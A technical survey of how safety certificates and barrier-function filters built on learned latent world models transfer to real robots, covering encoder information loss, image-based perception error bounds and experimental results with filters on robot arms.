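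For nonlinear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a simple way to prove that D is finite. Suppose the hidden variables start within V₀ of zero, the visible ones push them away from zero at a rate of at most κ, and any two hidden states on the same fibre approach each other at a rate of at least a. The hidden variables then stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. Doubling this distance bounds how far apart two states on a fibre can be, and multiplying by the steepest slope of h along the fibre gives a bound on D. For the tank with a = 0.8, the bound is 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) × 0.5 = 1.425, which is more than three times the true defect and far above the barrier's 0.5. The method can therefore show that D is finite, but a usable certificate may need a much tighter bound.

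### A test for linear systems

An encoder can omit a variable that affects later values of z. If z records only a car's position, no single z contains the car's speed, but the speed affects the next z. In a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu with z = Cx, we can identify exactly which directions in the state space never affect z, even at later times. Two states that differ only in such a direction always produce the same z, so they receive the same inputs. Their difference d follows ḋ = Ad, and the controller can't influence it.

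These hidden directions split into modes, each of which grows, decays or does neither. Mootz and colleagues call safety detectable through the encoder if every hidden mode that h depends on decays. In the tank with c = 0, safety is detectable when a is positive, but when a is negative it is detectable only if the weight on temperature in h is zero.

If safety is detectable, D is finite and every correctly calibrated latent barrier transfers with a finite margin. If it is not detectable, no continuous certificate exists, even for a controller that remembers the entire history of z. Checking detectability takes one matrix decomposition and one comparison with the gradient of h, so an engineer can do it before training a controller or a barrier. Control theorists already knew this property as functional detectability. *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear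 Systems* (Fernando, 2026) gives matrix rank conditions that test for it one eigenvalue at a time.

The theorem requires the safety function to be linear apart from a constant, the starting states to lie in a bounded set, and the part of the state that z reveals to stay bounded. A tank with c = 0.001 and a = −1 passes the test because its temperature counts as revealed. But the controller still has to keep the temperature bounded using a very faint signal, and the test doesn't show whether it can. The negative half also requires the starting set to contain a small ball around some state whose trajectory doesn't become safer without limit.

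The theorem excludes systems with hidden modes that neither grow nor decay. When a = 0, the tank neither cools nor heats itself, and ẋ₂ = b·x₁. The temperature then rises without limit if the heater setting stays at 0.5, but stays within a fixed range if the setting alternates evenly about zero. The hidden dynamics are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the defect is finite, and the engineer has to work out the defect from the reachable states. The cart under the balanced pole also has such a mode. With the pole upright and no force applied, a moving cart keeps moving, so its defect is infinite.

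### Does ordinary training keep the right information?

An encoder trained to predict the future can discard a variable that grows, even though such a variable soon dominates the system's motion. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict its own next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder that maps everything to zero would make prediction trivial, so training adds a penalty that pushes the latent states to spread out in a standard bell-shaped distribution.

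An encoder can minimize both parts of this loss while dropping every unstable mode. Suppose the system is linear and its unstable coordinates don't affect the stable ones. An encoder that keeps only the stable coordinates then allows perfect prediction, because their next values depend only on their current values and the input. If these coordinates have a bell-shaped distribution in the training data, rescaling them also satisfies the penalty. The tank has this structure when c = 0 and a < 0.

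This proves that the loss permits the failure, but not that training usually produces it. In a simulated cart-and-pole task with camera images, Toso and colleagues designed a standard linear controller from each learned model. The controller failed in all ten trials with ordinary training, but succeeded in all ten when they replaced the spreading penalty with a loss that requires the robot's actions to be predictable from the latent states before and after them. Planners that search over sequences of actions succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the ordinary models. The ordinary encoders had therefore kept enough information to balance the pole, but the models were too inaccurate near the upright position for the linear controller to work.

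The new loss preserves directions that the robot's actions can influence. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if a linear decoder can exactly reconstruct every action over a given number of steps, the encoder keeps every direction the actions can reach in that time. But safety can also depend on things the actions don't influence. In a follow-up, Mootz and colleagues used the new loss to train this kind of world model on a task where a planner pushes a ball through a maze containing one randomly placed block, which was visible in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter on the world model's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

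The ball's pushes can't move the block, so the action loss gives the encoder little reason to record where it is. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped only slightly, and the filter then distinguished 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder trained only on the labels raised this to 86%. The result comes from one maze and one training run of each world model, but it does show that an encoder can drop a hazard plainly visible in its input. A second encoder can recover such a hazard only if the sensors captured it, which rules out cases like the hot wax and colour camera in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

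### Training an encoder to keep the cart's position

Mootz and colleagues tested a more direct remedy on the cart and pole. They added a loss, the safety readout, which penalised an encoder if a linear function of z could not recover the cart's position. They trained 60 small encoders that reduce the four state variables to two numbers, 30 with the safety readout and 30 without. All the encoders learned to support a latent model and to let a linear controller imitate an expert. Both groups used matching random starts and the same 40 runs of 8 seconds.

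The two kinds imitated the expert equally well. Adding the readout loss reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 0.139 metres to 0.006 metres.

The estimate of the defect is the larger of two values. The first comes from pairs of visited states with nearly the same z but very different safety. For encoders without the readout loss, the worst pairs had the cart near the centre of the track in one state and about 1.5 metres away in the other. The second value comes from searching along each fibre for the least safe state within the range of the data. The median defect was 0.803 without the readout loss and 0.032 with it, and the two groups did not overlap.

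They then built a barrier for each encoder from the recovered position and lowered it until it didn't overstate safety at any visited state. The estimated bound is useful only if the barrier's highest value exceeds Lγ/α + D, since otherwise it can't show that any state is safe. With α = 4, this was true for 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout loss and for none of the 29 without it. (One encoder without the loss let the cart leave the track, so the researchers excluded it.) A smaller α makes the model-error margin larger. At α = 1, the bound was useful for only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout loss. It wasn't useful for any encoder without the loss at any α tested.

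The latent model's error did not reflect this difference. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.27 without the readout loss and from 0.38 to 3.49 with it, and it averaged higher for the encoders that ended up with a useful bound. A team that chose encoders by prediction error alone might well have chosen ones without a useful bound.

The fall in the defect is not very surprising, because safety in this task depends only on the cart's position. If a readout of position were never wrong by more than 6 millimetres, two states with the same encoding could differ by at most 12 millimetres in position, and so by at most 0.006 in safety. The loss therefore optimises almost the same quantity that the experiment measures. The remedy is harder to apply when nobody knows which variables safety depends on, or when those variables are missing from the training data.

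The experiment also doesn't show that the readout loss made the cart behave more safely, because all 59 remaining controllers kept it on the track, including the 30 without a useful bound at α = 4. The excluded encoder illustrates the danger. Its estimated defect was 0.75, but its barrier, calibrated on the four runs that stayed on the track, never exceeded 0.28. In the fifth run, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier was still 0.26.

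The 29 useful bounds aren't certificates either. The values of γ and D come from sampled states, and a worse state may lie between the samples or on a part of the fibre that no run visited. The estimates may also be too high, because lowering the barrier at the visited states already accounts for some of the variation within a fibre, and the calculation then counts the whole defect again. The researchers still counted the whole defect because they couldn't tell from the samples how much of it the unvisited states need. They also didn't build a safety filter from any of these barriers.

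All the encoders received the true state as input, and their training used true states, rates of change and an expert controller with access to everything. Robots that work from cameras usually have none of these. Often they have only labels that mark each outcome as safe or unsafe, which makes the defect D of little use for comparing encoders. If h is 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones, D is 1 whenever even one fibre contains both. The follow-up on the maze therefore measures how often similar latent states have conflicting labels.

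The theory assumes an encoder that depends only on the present state, but many world models compute z from a sequence of past images. History can help recover a variable that is missing from one image but affects later ones, such as a car's speed, but not a variable that never affects the images. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that memory can also introduce errors, since a model may lose an observation before it becomes relevant or keep relying on an outdated one. An engineer could treat the memory as part of the state and define fibres over both, but Mootz and colleagues leave extending their results to encoders that use history as an open problem.

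## Can the error of an encoder that reads images be bounded?

An engineer can bound the error of an image encoder only by assuming something about the images it will receive. The transfer theorem requires a bound γ that holds at every real state in the domain. With a camera, γ must also hold for every image that each state could produce. Nobody knows how to describe that set of images to a verifier, because no equation turns a car's position, the angle of the sun and the wetness of the road into the colour of each pixel.

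Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, split perception into a sensor, which turns the state and the environment into an image, and a network, which turns the image into a few numbers. They see no sense in trying to prove anything about the sensor, because an engineer may not know all the environmental factors or how they affect the image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, would have had to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway to directly verify a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still found no established method for modelling the range of real-world images.

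Most of this research uses encoders that estimate physical quantities, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Their latent state has units, so researchers can calculate the error as the difference between the output and a measurement. A latent state of 544 learned numbers has no true value to compare with, so researchers can measure only γ.

### Why a test set does not give a bound

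Suppose a camera estimates a car's distance from the lane centre. An engineer tests it at 11 points, one metre apart, along a road, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.05 metres. Halfway between two of the points, a shadow that resembles a lane marking throws the estimate off by 1 metre, but none of the 11 images reveals this error because it disappears 10 centimetres to either side.

To rule out such a spike, the engineer has to assume a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the error can change per metre. Every point on the stretch is within half a metre of a test point, so the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5K metres. This bound is 0.15 metres if K = 0.2, but 1.05 metres if K = 2. Reducing the larger bound to 0.15 metres takes a test point every 10 centimetres, or 101 images. Testing every combination of 101 values for each of four factors, such as position, heading, sun angle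 and road wetness, would require about 104 million images.

The test images aren't enough to determine K either. Errors at neighbouring points differ by at most 0.1 metres, which suggests that K is at most 0.1, but near the shadow the error increases by more than 9 metres per metre.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that machine learning theory mostly studies average error, whereas a safety guarantee needs a bound at every point. They use a simplified model in which the error at a state is at most

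Kr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training images taken within a distance r of that state and σ reflects noise in the labels. With K = 0.2, r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, having 25 nearby images gives a bound of 0.12, and 400 give 0.105. More images from the same neighbourhood never bring the bound below Kr = 0.1. Dean and colleagues connect this formula to a high-probability result for one class of regression methods, so applying it to a neural network is a further assumption.

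### Assuming a bound and adding a margin

If the engineer is willing to assume that the state estimate x̂ is never further than ε from the true state x, a filter can allow for the error. Write the rate of change of h as p(x) + q(x)·u, where p comes from the system's own motion and q is the effect of the input. The ordinary barrier inequality is p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ −αh(x), but the filter knows only x̂. Dean and colleagues therefore require

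p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂),

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ limit how fast p, αh and q change with the state. Moving from x̂ to x changes the three terms by at most εK₁, εK₂ and εK₃‖u‖, so an input that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the ordinary one at the true state. A function for which such an input always exists is a measurement-robust control barrier function.

In the coffee example, h = 1 − z, ż = u and α = 2, so K₂ = 2 and the other two constants are zero. If the height estimated from the camera image can be off by up to 0.1, the filter enforces u ≤ 2(0.9 − ẑ). The true height is at most 0.1 above the estimate, so u never exceeds the safe limit, 2(1 − z).

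Counting the same error as part of γ would require a far larger margin. In discrete time, an estimate that is 0.1 too low at one step and 0.1 too high at the next appears as an unpredicted movement of 0.2, so γ = 0.2. With a barrier rate of 0.1 per step, the margin Lγ/α is then 2, which is twice the height of the cup. The margin is this large because the transfer theorem covers model errors that push the same way at every step, whereas a measurement error of at most 0.1 can't accumulate.

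The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of the input depends on the state. If εK₃ is larger than the size of q(x̂), a stronger input lowers the left side of the inequality, and only the system's own motion can satisfy it. Dean and colleagues use this to calculate in advance how large an error the filter can tolerate at each state, so that engineers know where to collect the most training images. In practice, they let the filter violate the inequality at a high penalty when no input satisfies it, and the guarantee then no longer strictly holds.

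They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and pitch, and they set the assumed error bound, ε, to 0.2. The Segway left its safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust one. Even in this controlled setting, the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound.

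*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test. A Segway drove forward at up to 1 metre per second and had to stay within 2 metres of its origin. A stereo camera and commercial tracking software estimated its position. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With ε = 0.4 metres, both the estimate and the Segway stayed within the limit.

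The researchers chose 0.4 metres by comparing the camera's estimates with motion-capture and wheel measurements. The filter does not update that number in this experiment, so if a dark room raised the error to 0.6 metres, the filter would still allow for only 0.4. Choosing a very large ε from the start would make the filter too restrictive. Even an allowance of 0.4 metres on each side makes it treat a doorway as 0.8 metres narrower, which would keep many robots from getting through. Both papers also estimated some of their Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between sampled states, which has the same weakness as estimating K from the 11 test points.

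### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues trained a network to replace the camera on the wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's controller shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and steers accordingly. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and used them to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the simulator's. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences between images of the same state, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall.

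Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for the methods described earlier. Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest possible steering angles in each cell across all values of the two extra numbers. They used these ranges to work out which cells the aircraft could move to next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

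The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, the researchers measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. One version of the generator did badly on this measure because it produced only views between the dashes. Verifying the controller with that version would probably have been easier, since there were fewer images to cover, but the result would have been less useful. The version they used came much closer to the training images, but it is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly, so the proof may not apply even to the training images. They also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near ±1 often produced flawed images.

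All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, and a generator trained on this data can't be expected to produce images of a wet runway at dusk. Adding such images to the training set would help, but each new kind of variation may require another input to the generator, which makes verification much slower.

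### Working out how much error the system can tolerate

Hsieh and colleagues start from the error that the rest of the system can tolerate, instead of first bounding the encoder's error. For each true state, they define the set of outputs that the perception network may return. They fit the set's centre to data, then use program analysis to find the largest set around it that keeps the system safe. Later papers call this a perception contract. In the coffee example, the filter u ≤ 2(0.9 − ẑ) is safe under the contract that the estimate is never more than 0.1 below the true height.

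The contract is safe by construction, but the real network may not obey it. Hsieh and colleagues measure how often it does on samples, rather than trying to prove that it always does. They tested a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn, both in simulation. In some conditions the network's output fell within the contract more than 90% of the time, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the approach to aircraft that land by camera.

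A contract needs the true state as its input, so a robot can't check it while running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead uses a second network to predict, from the perception network's output, the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. The car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any control input that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

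The correction was tested in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two standard vision networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, and in none of the 9 with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the average drive by 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the predicted set.

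On held-out data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten images per second, that would be almost one miss per second, while the theorem holds only if there are none. Not every miss causes a crash, and the encoder's accuracy alone doesn't determine how safe the car is, because the controller also has a large effect. One controller was safe in all 15 of its foggy and rainy scenarios after the correction, while another failed in 9 of its 15 on the same roads in the same weather.

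### Replacing the bound with probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and calculate how often this leads to an accident. They studied TaxiNet, a network from Boeing that also estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading. They sorted its outputs into a few categories and counted its mistakes on 11,108 images. For heading, the results were:

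| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a simple model of the aircraft. At each step, the model draws a random estimate from the row for the true heading. A standard program then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation for 30 steps takes less than a tenth of a second, and its difficulty doesn't depend on the size of the network.

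The percentages are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probability, but they could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours. These intervals don't account for mistakes that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. With no such mistake in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence.

The model also samples each error independently, although a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. If an accident requires four wrong estimates in a row, and each estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability of an accident is 1 in 10,000 when the errors are independent but 1 in 10 when a single shadow causes all four.

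To reduce the mistakes, the researchers added a check on the network's internal activity that rejects images resembling earlier failures. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, up from 70%. The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, relax that last assumption. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of bright and dark images would give about 73%, which is wrong for both conditions. They instead build a separate table of mistakes for each condition and derive a limit on the accident probability that holds for any order of conditions. The guarantee covers only conditions that someone has listed and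 collected images for, so tables for bright light and darkness would not extend it to snow.

Two other papers address the gap between the table and the real network. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) aims to build the perception model so that the computed probability of staying safe is never higher than the true one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds an offline stage that validates the guarantee in the setting where the system will operate. Conformal calibration, which a later section covers, is another way to attach a probability to an error bound.

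### Encoding every state the system might be in

In the quadrotor experiment in *From Points to Sets*, the program recalculates the margin at every step instead of using a fixed one. It starts with a box around the estimated state, allowing errors of 0.05 in position and velocity and 0.02 in angles, and computes a set that contains the encoding of every state in the box.

For a single linear layer this is simple arithmetic. Suppose z = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, where x₁ is uncertain by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.15. Then z is uncertain by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. If z is 0.95 at the centre, the barrier 1 − z is 0.05 there but −0.03 at the worst point, so the system passes a check of the centre alone but fails a check of the whole set. For curved activation functions, the program uses straight lines, much as bound propagation does.

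This kind of disagreement occurred in 135 of 3,324 barrier evaluations, or 4.1%. Of these, 119 involved the barrier for vertical clearance, where the gap between the centre and the worst point averaged 0.070. For the barrier that limits the load's swing, the average gap was only 0.006. A fixed margin of 0.031, the average over all barriers and steps, was too small for vertical clearance and five times too large for swing, and only two of the five flights succeeded with it. The comparison would have been fairer if it had also tested a margin of 0.095, which would have covered every recorded gap.

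Although the flights succeeded, the transfer theorem guarantees nothing about the quadrotor, because the latent model's largest error, 2.46, was far too large. The encoder also read the 16 numbers of the simulated state, not images. With a camera, the program would need the set of all images that the states in the box could produce, and nobody can write that set down.

A box around the pixel values is a poor substitute for the set of images a camera could produce. If a slight movement shifts a white line by one pixel, the pixels along its edges switch between black and white. A box that contains both images also includes every combination of shades for those pixels, and almost all of the resulting images are ones no camera would produce. An image generator could supply a better set, but the guarantee would then cover only the images the generator can produce, as with the taxiing aircraft.

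The US National Science Foundation is funding *Latent Representation Learning for Verifiable Sensor Rich Systems*, a project led by one of the researchers who proved the transfer theorem, until July 2028. The project is meant to provide high-probability confidence sets for latent states computed from camera and laser data, and to handle the change in the data once a learned controller starts choosing where the robot goes.

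### Errors that no encoder can remove

Better sensing or more training can reduce some of these errors. TaxiNet does much better on bright images than on dark ones, so stronger lights on the aircraft or more training on dark images might help.

Other errors remain because the image never contained the information. If the coffee is in an opaque cup and the camera is level with it, every height from empty to the rim produces the same picture. The best estimate is 0.5, and it can be wrong by 0.5 however good the encoder is and however many images it trains on. Whenever one image is consistent with a range of values, the worst-case error is at least half that range. A measurement-robust filter with ε = 0.5 would enforce u ≤ 2(0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the arm could never let the coffee rise. Moving the camera above the cup would solve the problem.

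Dean and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each image determines the state uniquely. A contract can include them because it compares the network's output with the true state, so any error caused by missing information is counted. A measurement of γ can miss them, as in the tank example, where γ was zero.

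## How have certificates over learned world models fared on robots?

Safety filters that run on learned world models have greatly reduced spills on real robot arms, and in one set of 60 runs a filter prevented every spill. They have also failed, for example when a bag was stiffer than those in the training data or when the camera didn't show the hazard. None comes with a proof about the real robot, or even about its own latent model. The evidence comes from trials of whole robots and measurements of individual parts.

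### How a latent safety filter works

Most of these systems follow the design by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy from the first section, which combines a world model, a failure classifier and a safety filter. The classifier's score ℓ(z) is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones. The filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that gives each state a value V. V measures how close the system will come to failure with the best possible actions from that state onward, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable.

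A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns V and a backup policy meant to keep V high. It trains on runs simulated in the latent model instead of on the robot, and each run starts from the encoding of a recorded image.

On the robot, the filter predicts the next latent state for each action the ordinary controller proposes. If V at that state is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

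During training, the program adjusts V until it roughly satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions.

Suppose the coffee is at height 0.8 and rising by 0.2 per step, and the arm can slow the rise by 0.1 per step. The coffee reaches 1.0 and then 1.1 before it stops rising. If ℓ is 1 minus the height, ℓ is 0.2 now but V is −0.1, so a spill is certain although the coffee is still inside the cup. If the coffee starts at 0.6 and rises at the same initial speed, it peaks at 0.9 and V is 0.1.

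Under the formula, V(z) is at most the highest V reachable in one step, so some action always keeps V from falling. An exact V would therefore be a control barrier function wherever V ≥ 0.

The learned V is only an approximation, and part of its error comes from the discount factor that the program uses to make the learning converge. Discounting gives later failures less weight. Suppose ℓ is 1 for safe states and −1 for failed ones, and the discount factor is 0.95. A state that is certain to fail k steps later then has the value 1 − 2(0.95)ᵏ. This is positive for k ≥ 14, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the robot enter a state that is certain to fail 14 or more steps later. Raising the threshold to 0.3, the value the researchers used on their arm, blocks states that are certain to fail within 20 steps.

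### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough that V can be computed exactly. Given images and the car's heading, the filter classified 1% to 2% of the unsafe states as safe. The exact solution avoids the obstacle from all 250 starting states tested, and the learned backup policy avoided it from 240. A policy trained the same way on the car's true position avoided it from 246, so some of the failures probably come from the reinforcement learning rather than the encoder.

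In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier labeled the state a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

The researchers recorded 1,300 runs of the real arm with an open bag of sweets, including 150 deliberate spills. They then tested the filter with a controller trained to lift the bag by its closed end. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained controller dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

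The same filter also worked on bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder mapped the stiffer bags close to the training bags, while the latent model had learned only how the training bags move. If so, the model error γ was much larger for the stiffer bags, and the filter had no way to detect this.

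### Why the learned value makes a poor barrier

A filter that switches between two controllers can prevent a spill by stopping the task. A barrier filter instead selects the safe action closest to the proposed one. An exact V is a control barrier function, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found two reasons why the learned V works badly in a barrier filter.

The first is the classifier. People label images only as safe or failed, so ℓ stays near its maximum until the spill and then drops sharply. V is then near its maximum in almost every state from which the arm can still avoid a spill. Nearly every action that doesn't make a spill unavoidable satisfies the barrier inequality, so the filter intervenes as late as a switch would. The paper proves that, under conditions on the dynamics and the discount factor, the steepness of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of ℓ. A gentle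 ℓ therefore gives a gentle V. The proof doesn't establish that a steep ℓ always gives a steep V, though the simulations suggest that it often does.

The second is the training data. The network that scores actions learns mostly from the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter needs accurate scores for actions close to the ordinary controller's, such as dragging the bag along the table, but the training data contains hardly any such actions.

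To fix the first problem, the researchers added a penalty that pushes the slope of ℓ towards a fixed value along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The penalty requires no new labels. To fix the second, they took half of the training runs from a task-oriented controller. The finished filter samples up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds, keeps those that satisfy the inequality, and chooses the one most like the proposed action. If none satisfies it, the filter uses the backup policy.

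On a simulated car, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in ℓ from 1.2 to 0.17. With the penalty, the barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller than those of a switching filter using the same V, compared with 13% smaller without it. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the penalty also made the switching filter's corrections larger. The barrier filter's own average correction fell from 1.3 to 1.1, or about 15%.

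The gain was much clearer on the real arm. The researchers ran each version 60 times on the bag of sweets, with a controller that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift it.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

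All three filters prevented every spill, but only the last let the arm finish most of its lifts. In a separate test, a barrier filter trained without the ordinary controller's runs spilled in 20% of trials. Zero spills in 60 runs is strong evidence that the filter helps, but the true spill rate could still be nearly 5%. A gentler barrier also has a smaller L and so needs a smaller margin Lγ/α, but the required margin is unknown because the paper doesn't estimate γ.

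### Detecting unfamiliar situations

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, is the source of the first section's example, in which a world model's training data never showed the robot, a simulated car, entering the failure region. When the model had to predict a run into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted latent state looked entirely normal, so checking that state alone would not reveal the error.

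Seo and colleagues instead check each transition. They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The researchers measure this difference in a way designed to exclude ordinary randomness in the motion, and count any transition above a threshold as a failure. The backup policy then learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions as well as known failures.

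The researchers tested the new filter on a simulated car whose 1,000 training runs never entered the failure region. It identified 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter that checked only how unusual the predicted latent state was. In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

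The threshold comes from held-out runs similar to the training data, so its statistical guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions but not the number of unfamiliar ones the filter will miss. The researchers also warn that the model can be wrong about a familiar transition. Disagreement between the networks is therefore a useful sign that γ may be large, but it doesn't bound γ.

### Hazards that the camera does not show

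*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, examines two ways missing information can make a safety filter fail on a real robot arm.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it from going above 72°C. The ordinary controller left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded in all 20 when it also had an infrared camera.

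The researchers estimated the share of uncertainty about the safety label that each camera's images remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all. This share, called normalised mutual information, was 0.221 for the colour camera and 0.801 for the infrared one. The two cameras looked much closer when judged by classification accuracy, which was 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. Accuracy can mislead when failures are rare, because a classifier that always predicts "safe" is usually right.

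In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera can't show whether an upright bottle is full, but it shows a spill clearly once it has happened, and its mutual information with the safety label was 0.962. The filter in this task had no V. It used the world model to predict the next 16 steps and switched to a backup plan if the predicted chance of a spill was too high.

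Before turning this filter on, the researchers let the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times and recorded the predictions. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so for only one.

The wax task violates condition 3, because safe and overheated wax can look alike and share an encoding. The rice task mainly violates condition 2. A full bottle that hasn't spilled yet is still safe, but the latent model can't distinguish it from an empty one when predicting the next steps. Mutual information with the current label therefore didn't reveal the problem. Average prediction accuracy didn't either, since the two rice models scored 0.988 and 0.991 out of 1 over 16 steps. The difference appeared only in the cases where the models disagreed, and the model with touch was right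 in about three-quarters of those.

For each task, the researchers found a partial remedy that needs only the colour camera once the robot is running. For the wax, they trained the world model to reconstruct the infrared image from the colour one. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the mutual information was no higher, at 0.15. The extra training apparently taught the backup policy that lifting the pan cools the wax, but the filter still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature. On an infrared scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with wide variation, while the filter with its own infrared camera intervened at about 0.70.

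For the rice, they lowered the threshold until only about 12% of spills should get through, which meant a predicted spill probability of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the one with touch. Both filters then let 14% of the full bottles spill. At that spill rate, the camera-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours with empty bottles, while the one with touch blocked 40%.

### New hazards and directly trained barriers

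The filters described so far learn to avoid one kind of failure, fixed before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. A small network compares the current latent state with the encoded picture, and their similarity replaces the classifier. In simulated driving, the backup policy avoided the chosen hazard from 92.4% of the starting states where avoiding it was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed hazard.

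On a real arm that swept objects across a table, the filter also recognised a forbidden region halfway between two of the regions used to train three fixed filters. None of the fixed filters reacted to it. The similarity threshold is calibrated on labelled pairs of images but then applied to V, on the assumption that the errors in V are small. The picture also has to resemble images from the world model's training data.

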